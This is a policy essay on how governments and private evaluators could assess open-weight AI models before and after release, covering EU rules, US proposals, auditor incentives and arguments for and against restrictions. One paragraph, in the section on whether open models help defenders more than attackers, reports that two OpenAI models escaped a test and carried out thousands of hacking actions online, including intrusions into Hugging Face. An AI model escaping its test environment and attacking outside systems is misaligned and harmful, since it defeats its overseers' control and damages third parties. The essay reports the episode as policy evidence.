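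Congress could use a short definition to make clear that the law covers open-source releases. An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines "deploy" to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". The bill would have the government test advanced systems before they reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

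### What EU law already requires

The European Union has binding rules, but they don't require approval before a model is published. Its AI Act of 2024 sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

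Developers of genuinely free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork required under the act for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Whether such a model is open or closed, its developer must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the act's preamble, this notice is especially important for models whose developers plan an open release, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

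The law covers foreign developers who put their models on the EU market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Once a model's weights are public, a recall order can do little beyond removing the official copy, so the early notice is more useful. If the Commission reacts quickly, it can examine a model and demand changes while the weights are still private.

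In practice the developer assesses its own model and publishes it unless the Commission objects. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a similar emerging agreement, in which companies write and publish safety frameworks. The proposal requires more of open-model developers than NTIA ever asked, but much less than a licence would.

### Models published abroad

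The most obvious difficulty is that a national rule mainly binds companies the nation can punish. In early December, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the best closed models than the best Chinese open-weight model was. If the US government had blocked the American model, attackers could still have downloaded the stronger Chinese one.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 5% chance that a new open model will cause 200 more break-ins at clinics a year than it prevents, for two years. The expected harm is 0.05 × 200 × 2, or 20 break-ins. An assessor who catches half of all dangerous models would prevent 10 of these on average. A month-long assessment would lead to about 1.2 break-ins because clinics couldn't use the model to repair their systems during that time, so the assessment would clearly be worthwhile.

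If a company abroad publishes an equally capable model three months later, blocking the first model prevents only three months of harm, or 0.05 × ½ × 200 × ¼ = 1.25 break-ins. This is only slightly more than the same loss of 1.2 from requiring the assessment. The assessment would be clearly worthwhile again if the foreign government also assessed models before publication, or if the domestic model was far ahead of anything from abroad.

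Critics add that strict American rules would strengthen China's position. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress and would push the world towards Chinese models. Universities, start-ups and many governments can't afford to train a frontier model, so they will build on whatever is open. This is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against an assessment that takes a few weeks and lets most models through, since few universities would switch to a Chinese model over such a short delay.

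MacCarthy takes a similar middle position. He thinks banning open models, foreign or domestic, is a terrible idea, but he would still require developers to reduce the foreseeable risks of ordinary use to acceptable levels. According to Cheung and Wang, the discussion in Washington had turned by July to banning open-weight models by country of origin. Such a ban would block harmless Chinese models and allow dangerous American ones. Assessing each model would avoid both problems.

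### Controls on hosts and computing services

The United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights, Cheung and Wang write. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the framework two days before it was due to take effect. Chinese legal scholars have noted that uploading weights to Hugging Face, the American website where most developers share open models, counts as publication under US law, and that this lets Chinese models spread freely. As a result, Anthropic needed a licence in June to let a foreign customer send questions to Fable 5, but the same customer could have downloaded the whole model without one if Anthropic had published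 the weights.

Export controls on model weights would be a clumsy remedy. Another article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls and paying more attention to the companies that provide access to models. Khawam's article does not go that far, arguing that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints".

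One option is a law that forbids Hugging Face and similar sites from carrying a model above a certain level of ability until it has passed an assessment, wherever its developer is based. This would make Chinese models harder to find and might persuade Moonshot to submit its next one. But people could still share the file by BitTorrent or download it from a Chinese site. A skilled criminal group would need only one working link, so the law would mostly hinder casual users.

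Modified copies of models, or derivatives, are a further problem for hosts. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. Testing them one at a time, at a week each, would take more than 1,900 years. A host would have to let most derivatives through and screen only those that are unusually popular or whose makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards. EU rules leave a similar gap. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

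Computing services look like a better place to act, because the largest models are hard to run at home. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because few people could run the models on a threatening scale.

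Most users pay another company to run such a model for them. That company sees their requests, so a law could make it screen those requests and ban abusive customers, much as the developer of a closed model does. This would restore some of the safeguards that publication removes, and it would work for Chinese models running in American data centres. Screening would be harder for a company that only rents out machines, because it knows who is paying but not what they are asking the model. If it had to inspect its customers' work, hospitals and banks would lose the privacy that draws many of them to open models.

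These controls also weaken over time. Compressed versions of a model need less memory, and smaller models tend to catch up with larger ones. Foreign data centres lie outside American law, and intelligence services have data centres of their own. Controls on computing could still help by giving clinics some months to repair their systems, but they can't permanently keep an ability from people determined to get it.

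Screening requirements would also meet strong resistance. According to Lawfare, there has been talk in Washington of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions an option. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, and some of these companies would have to do the screening.

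### Where to draw the line

Even a government that could enforce decisions on publication would need a rule for making them, and there is no agreed rule. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, compares AI with nuclear facilities, which regulators sort into hazard categories, each with required safeguards. It would give federal agencies and national laboratories six months to write a similar scale for AI. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents.

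The comparison fits closed models better than open ones. A laboratory handling a more dangerous virus can add airlocks and protective suits, and the developer of a closed service can add screening and identity checks. A developer can add few safeguards to a file that strangers will run on their own machines, so for open weights, most of the scale would reduce to a single threshold above which nobody may publish.

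Computing power is a simpler measure, and both the EU and the FRONTIER Act's drafters chose it because officials can check it before anyone tests the model. But it is a poor guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a dangerous model can fall below a fixed threshold. Chinese developers have a strong reason to use less computing power because they have fewer chips. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made the problem worse by letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

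The July text also proposes a test for which risks count. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, leaving aside information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. Other AI models don't count as "elsewhere", so a developer could defend a release by pointing to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's open model that gives them. This would keep a series of small releases from raising the baseline, the problem that NTIA recognised but left unresolved. However, officials might block a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already download.

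The proposals also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under the July version's emergency power, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing if the developer challenged it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues put the burden on the developer instead. When there is little evidence, the two rules lead to opposite results. A lack of evidence led NTIA to advise against restrictions in 2024, but under the rule in *Beyond the Binary*, it could have kept the most capable models closed.

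## The case for accredited private evaluators and an industry standards body

Under several American proposals, private evaluators would do most of the testing of AI models, and the government would supervise the evaluators instead of testing every model itself. This could work well for a large American company that sells access to a closed model. It suits open models less well, because in most versions evaluators test a model only if its developer takes part, and the developers of the most capable open models are in China.

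### How private evaluation would work

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to publish the weights. A standards body has already set the tests, which might include an attack on a simulated company network. An accreditor has formally recognized several laboratories as competent to run specific tests, so a laboratory might be accredited for cybersecurity but not for biology. The company hires one of these laboratories, or a fund that many companies pay into hires one. The laboratory runs the tests and reports the results, which the government then uses, for instance, to decide whether the company has met a legal duty or whether federal agencies may buy the model.

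Other industries have long worked this way. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, and TÜV organisations now inspect cars and medical devices.

Private companies and governments already share a little of the work of evaluating AI. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. Scale developed it through a partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

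### Speed, pay, access and politics

Supporters of private evaluation expect private evaluators to grow faster and pay better than a government agency. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a range of commercial and non-profit auditors, partly so that society doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks industry should fund a testing body because it needs substantial money to attract world-class staff and buy computing power, as he writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

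Private evaluation may not be faster. In a commentary on OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that hardly anyone is yet qualified to audit the most advanced AI. Governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, as with cloud services for federal agencies. There are only about five leading AI developers, so the government might get started sooner by testing their models itself.

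Counting open models weakens this reply a little. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Amazon would bring the number of developers to about a dozen, which one well-staffed institute could still handle. Only derivative models are numerous enough to need an industry of evaluators, and most of their developers cannot afford an audit.

Another argument for private evaluators is access to confidential information, which AI companies already give to financial auditors and to the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to get similar access, including to training processes, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four levels. The lowest matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. An audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody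 can yet carry out audits at either of the top two levels.

Evaluators' access to an open model matters most before release, because afterwards anyone can test the weights. Even then, outsiders can't see the training data or the developer's own test results. Private evaluators have no special right to any of this. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and under non-disclosure agreements, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026).

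Supporters also hope that private evaluators would be less exposed to changes of government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) cites two Supreme Court decisions that its authors believe will make federal agencies less independent and less expert. The worry is reasonable after the US centre's past year. But private evaluators face political problems too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. If the government decides whose reports count, a new administration can stop accepting reports from evaluators it dislikes.

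### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists, which also published the CAISI+ plan, wants Congress to create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a federal body that would directly oversee AI auditing firms. It would cover AI in general, and its main job would be to act as an intermediary between developers and their auditors.

At present, a developer either tests its own model or picks a vendor to do it. Under the federation's plan, auditors would have to meet minimum standards to be accredited. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the accredited auditors, including new firms trying to enter the market. The clearinghouse would assign the auditor for each audit. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't reward a lenient firm by hiring it again.

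Opting in makes the most sense for a company whose customers want reassurance. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers might well prefer one that an accredited auditor has examined. But the audit would not cover a version that a supplier fine-tuned before selling it to the hospital.

### Plans modelled on Wall Street's self-regulator

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Hassabis hoped to have the AI body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

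The body would set a threshold on a group of tests, and any model that reached it would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for abilities that affect national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and could also look for signs of deception. The leading developers would help write the first tests, but eventually the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a Frontier-class model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the American market.

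The idea quickly found support. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised it. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a similar body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would oversee the new body, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants stricter oversight by a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

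Hassabis would give representatives of the open-source community seats on the board, and says the rules could cover open and closed models from any country. He told Axios that open models could have today's cyber abilities, along with much graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months. His threshold would also suit open models better than the limits on computing power in EU law, because it would cover a model trained with little computing power if the model scored well enough.

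However, the body would regularly update the threshold to keep pace with new abilities, and models below it would be exempt. If the threshold stayed close to the best closed model, an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind, could escape review even though its release would make an ability available without safeguards for the first time. Brundage and colleagues avoid this by counting any model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. For open models, a threshold set at a fixed level of dangerous ability would be better still, since a model can remain dangerous after better ones are released.

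The rule about the American market could keep a Chinese company from offering its model as a service in the United States, but it could not keep an American from downloading the weights.

### OpenAI's plan and the state audit laws

OpenAI's June 2026 plan would give private firms two jobs alongside the US centre's own evaluations, which could not block a release. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. Organisations certified by the centre would also carry out periodic technical assessments of matters such as how well the developer protects its unreleased weights. The centre could give grants to new evaluators so that there would be enough of them.

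OpenAI would also forbid federal agencies to run frontier systems on government computers unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This may be the plan's most effective incentive for foreign developers, because it takes away customers without requiring the company to sign anything. But OpenAI wants these evaluations to cover the system as people use it, including its safeguards, not just the model. For an open model, that means testing each agency's or supplier's own version, and a good result for one version would be little evidence about the safety of a copy on a criminal's computer.

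Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that requirements should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and that safety policy shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". He says most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than ability. That is true, but it gives no reason to exempt the few that come close to the best closed models.

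Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California's legislature has passed two bills that were awaiting the governor's decision when Lehane endorsed them in September. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence.

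A yearly audit can show whether a company keeps its promises, but it is too infrequent to check each open model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days apart. At that rate, a company would make three or four irreversible releases between audits.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

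*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards for the auditor to check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

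Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's loophole "giant" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules, but it's a fair question. The commitments Stan lists don't include common tests or an accreditor. There is also a simpler gap for open models, since the six signatories don't include Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, or any Chinese company.

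### Who would pay for three different developers

The designs differ most when the developer has no money or does not want to take part. The table shows who would choose the evaluator and who would pay it if each of three developers wanted to publish a model's weights. Some entries are inferences, because few of the proposals discuss such cases.

| Design | Large US company | University group with no audit budget | Foreign company that has signed nothing |
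|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company chooses and pays, if it has signed | Nobody | Nobody |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The company pays for an independent audit | Probably nobody | The company, if the law covers it and Illinois can enforce it |
| OpenAI's plan | The company pays its auditor; the government runs its own evaluation | Nobody, unless the model is among the most capable | Perhaps the company or its US supplier, to win federal customers |
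| Hassabis's plan | The standards body tests, mostly with industry money | Nobody, unless the model is frontier-class | The standards body, if the company submits the model |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse chooses; industry fees pay | Nobody, unless the group opts in | Nobody, unless the company opts in |
| Pooled fund | The fund chooses and pays | The fund, if its rules allow | The fund, if its rules allow |

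All of the designs can handle a large US company like Meta, which has signed the accord and can easily afford an auditor. The remaining difficulty is making sure someone tests the weights, with the safeguards removed, before Meta publishes them.

An exemption usually makes sense for the university group. A small model that a few researchers train from scratch is unlikely to add much risk, and an audit fee might stop them from publishing it. But if the group fine-tunes GLM-5.3 on virology papers, the new model might be more dangerous than the original in that subject, even though the group spent only a few thousand dollars. A rule based on the developer's revenue would miss it. Under Hassabis's plan, the fine-tuned model could count as frontier-class because of its test scores, and the standards body could pay for testing from its own budget.

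The foreign company is the most important of the three cases, since it could be Moonshot or Z.ai. A private evaluator can test a published model without the company's permission, but somebody else has to pay, and at present that is often British and American taxpayers. An American cloud company that wants to offer the model could also pay, and would have good reason to if its customers or insurers insisted on testing. Testing a model before its weights are released still requires the developer's cooperation, or at least a period like the 11 days when Kimi K3 was available only as a service.

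A pooled fund could cover both the university group and the foreign company. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that leading AI companies contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million each on spending of $19–100 billion. Contributions from all six signatories of the accord would total $60–300 million. A tenth of that, $6–30 million, could go to evaluating models whose developers contribute nothing. By comparison, the US centre's whole budget was $10 million a year in mid-2025. Nearly all the money could go to staff because computing would cost little. At AISI's prices, ten runs of GLM-5.2 on the simulated company network cost about $460.

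Koivula and Tlaie don't say that their fund should cover outsiders, and its contributors might object to paying for tests of their rivals. They might also favor such tests for commercial reasons, since a bad report on a free Chinese model would help them sell their own. The fund's managers would need to choose models by a published rule, such as testing every open model above a certain level of ability.

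### Would evaluators please the companies that pay them?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to judge the developer's models leniently. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

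Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent AI assessment, argues in its *Congressional Briefing* that a well-designed market would reward rigour. That depends on the customer, because an insurer or a hospital wants to know about a model's faults, whereas a developer close to its release date may prefer not to.

Assigning evaluators at random would remove much of the incentive. Suppose four of five accredited evaluators would wrongly pass a dangerous model 20% of the time, and the fifth would do so 60% of the time. A developer that can choose will go to the fifth, so a dangerous model has a 60% chance of passing. With random assignment, the chance falls to (4 × 20% + 60%) ÷ 5, or 28%. The four stricter evaluators would also no longer lose business for being strict. The clearinghouse could assign auditors this way, although the federation asks only that assignment be neutral.

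Random assignment works less well when few evaluators have the right skills. If only two can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and one of them is the lenient firm, the chance of a wrong pass is 40%. Random assignment also can't help if the tests are too easy. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but require non-industry money for deciding what "safe" means. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, so that a company couldn't withdraw either after a bad report.

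Pooled funding breaks the direct financial link between a developer and its evaluator, but evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. Other proposals address this remaining dependence. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate evaluators after a set period. Brundage and colleagues would make evaluators disclose their financial ties and require a waiting period before people moved between evaluators and AI companies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that without safeguards like these, outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

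Lenient evaluators would be easier to catch with open models than with closed ones. Any competent laboratory can download the weights of an open model and repeat the auditor's tests, whereas outsiders can test a closed model only through a service that the developer controls and can change at any time. After an open model's release, the accreditor could have a second laboratory repeat a random sample of audits without asking the developer or telling the first evaluator in advance. This would come too late to stop a dangerous release, but knowing it might happen would give evaluators good reason to be honest the first time.

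## The case against a special assessment body for open models

Supporters of public and private assessors assume that open models need more testing. Opponents include free-market think tanks, chip makers and companies that host open models. Some fear that testing will become a licensing requirement for publishing models, and others that it will cost more than it achieves. Few object to evaluation itself, and their arguments against restricting open models are much stronger than their arguments against testing them.

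### What people would lose under restrictions

On 24 July 2026, the day after British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3, 25 companies signed an open letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty" (Fortune, 2026).

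Scientists who want to trace how a model reaches an answer need to see its weights, the numbers inside it, which a closed service doesn't show them. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of its 2024 report, cites researchers who used the weights of Mistral 7B to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. It also quotes EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, which argues that open weights let many more people study safety than the few at AI companies.

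The letter's signers also expect open models to increase competition and lower prices. A factory can run a small, specialised model for routine jobs and pay for a frontier model only for hard problems. Several cloud companies can offer the same open model, so no single seller sets the price.

Some users care more about control. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in June, after the US government's export order, a foreign hospital that relied on it would have lost access overnight, while one running an open model on its own computers would have been unaffected. Governments also worry about losing access this way, and that worry is a large part of what people in this debate mean by sovereignty.

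Many people already use open models. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025, after both figures had nearly doubled. According to The Digital Insider's *Hugging Face calls for open-source focus in the AI Action Plan*, the company had earlier asked the White House to prioritise open-source development in the plan, arguing that innovation comes from many kinds of institutions.

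Many of the signers would profit from a growing market for open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run them, and Amazon makes the best American one. But Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, also signed (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), while Anthropic did not.

Testing open models would not remove any of these benefits, which all depend on publication. A government can download GLM-5.3 and test it without limiting anyone else's use of it. The signers seem to accept this. They oppose "premature restrictions" but praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and ask policymakers to invest in shared evaluation frameworks.

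### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

The signers admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have, and that many outside experts will find flaws a single company would miss. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. An example came that month, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test and carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to Hugging Face, whose systems they broke into. The episode shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, but it reveals little about what criminals would do with an equally capable model they could download.

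Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) recounts Dario Amodei's reply for Anthropic, three days after the letter. Amodei does not want to ban open models, but thinks openness is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that evidence can settle such questions before release.

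Anthropic sells closed models and could gain from rules that slow its open rivals, but Amodei's distinction is a good one. The letter's argument works better for cybersecurity than for biology, because a clinic can often install a software fix within days, while vaccinating a country takes far longer. Even in cybersecurity, attackers may get in first, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed.

### NTIA's finding and the evidence since

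Opponents can also argue that a new open model barely changes what criminals can already do, in which case an assessor would spend tens of millions of dollars a year measuring tiny differences. Databricks, a data and AI company, told NTIA that the biggest risks it saw would come from prohibiting open weights.

In July 2024 NTIA found too little evidence on marginal risk to conclude that restrictions were "currently appropriate", or that they would "never be appropriate in the future". It considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, partly because a ban would also stop researchers and officials from learning about open models. The evidence had large gaps. For example, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that none of the small studies so far had evaluated how much a model trained on virology literature would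 help someone develop a biological weapon.

This finding supports the opponents of restrictions, but if the marginal risk is unmeasured, that is a reason to assess the models. NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models should undergo testing before developers release the weights, and to publish as many of the results as possible.

Evidence since then, such as AISI's cybersecurity tests, has weakened the idea that open models are too far behind to matter. But most of this evidence is about what models can do, and a government that repeated NTIA's review today would still struggle to say how many extra attacks a release had caused.

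The opponents' best recent evidence is the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which found recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks. But the best American models are closed, so an open model that is weaker than Fable 5 could still be the strongest one available to a criminal who has lost access to them.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

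Requiring a licence to publish might also violate the US Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing, and some courts have extended its protection to source code, including in *Bernstein v. United States*, a mathematician's challenge to export rules on encryption software. Mozilla told NTIA that a similar argument could apply to model weights. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. It argued that people who want to publish weights have "a protected speech interest in doing so".

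NTIA also cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. The comparison with source code is weak in one respect, because programmers read source code to learn ideas from one another, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. Researchers do learn from weights by studying them with software, however, so it's hard to predict what a court would decide.

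Even if the courts ruled that weights are speech, most kinds of assessment would probably survive. An agency that downloads a model, tests it and reports the results doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Mandatory transparency reports are more doubtful, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. G.S. Hans, another legal scholar, warned NTIA that such requirements could face challenges. The free speech objection is strongest against advance approval under the MONITOR Act, and weakest against the work that AISI and the US centre already do on published models.

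### Objections to testing itself

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, argues against federal testing in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). Testers can examine the same version of a closed model that customers will use, but once open weights are released, people fine-tune them, compress them and connect them to tools. A federal test could therefore be obsolete within days, he argues, and still give the model a "misleading government-approved glow".

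The objection that open models can change after testing is strong against certificates of safety but weaker against warnings. New tools or further training can make a model more dangerous than it was when tested, so a certificate goes out of date sooner than a warning. If a model can build a working attack on the day of the test, people who download it start with that ability, whatever they change later. An assessor could reduce the problem by publishing what it found a model able to do, with the date and exact version, and never declaring a model safe.

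False alarms are another reason to keep testing separate from permission to publish. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 open models are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones. If every flag blocked publication, the government would block more than five harmless models for each dangerous one. If a flag only led to a more careful second test, the false alarms would require 98 extra tests.

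Oktenli also argues that mandatory testing before release would favour the largest companies, because they can absorb months of legal and compliance costs that small developers and research groups cannot. NTIA listed similar drawbacks even for monitoring, which could burden small companies, expose trade secrets and use up public money without reducing the risks much. These burdens depend on the design. If the government pays and tests models after release, developers bear almost none of them, but they lose the chance to fix a model while its weights are still private.

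An assessor that concentrates on the most capable models would miss some of the harm that open models already cause. NTIA notes that people use models far smaller than those its report covers to make sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented. Testing frontier models for hacking skill would not prevent this. The police and the sites that host the smaller models may be better able to act, and some of the money for a new body might do more good if it went to them.

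Oktenli does want some assessment. Open-weight developers would publish evaluations that others can repeat, describe how they trained and fine-tuned the model, and provide its hash, a short code for checking that two copies are identical. Testers would concentrate on working systems with access to passwords, browsers and live networks. This plan is sensible for the firms that run such systems, but a criminal won't submit a system for testing, and without some kind of assessor nobody would have the job of repeating the developers' evaluations.

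### The White House framework of August 2026

Oktenli defended a decision by the Trump administration. On 2 June the president signed an executive order for voluntary tests of how well advanced models can hack, and officials finished the framework by early August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. It also explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Developers of covered models can give officials access for up to 30 days before release.

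The White House seems to have given no public reason for leaving out open models, so outsiders have guessed. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks it fears a closed "AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note that open models don't yet match the best American models, and describe an administration trying to limit security risks without losing the race with China.

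Nvidia may also have had some influence. Its staff took part in the meetings about the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Huang had met Trump the week before. Neither fact shows that the company obtained the exemption.

In practice the exemption mostly affects American open models, such as Amazon's Ergo. Critics object that it leaves out the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but a voluntary programme would probably not have reached them. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the programme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

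Open-model developers disagree about whether testing helps them. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that some people expect it to help companies catch up with the leaders, since the companies behind will face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and companies that work with open weights aren't sure whether they may submit a model. Testing can therefore harm small developers if it costs too much or is open only to their rivals. Offering a free test to any developer who asks would avoid both problems.

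The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public doesn't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access to the models, and the test of hacking ability is classified. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

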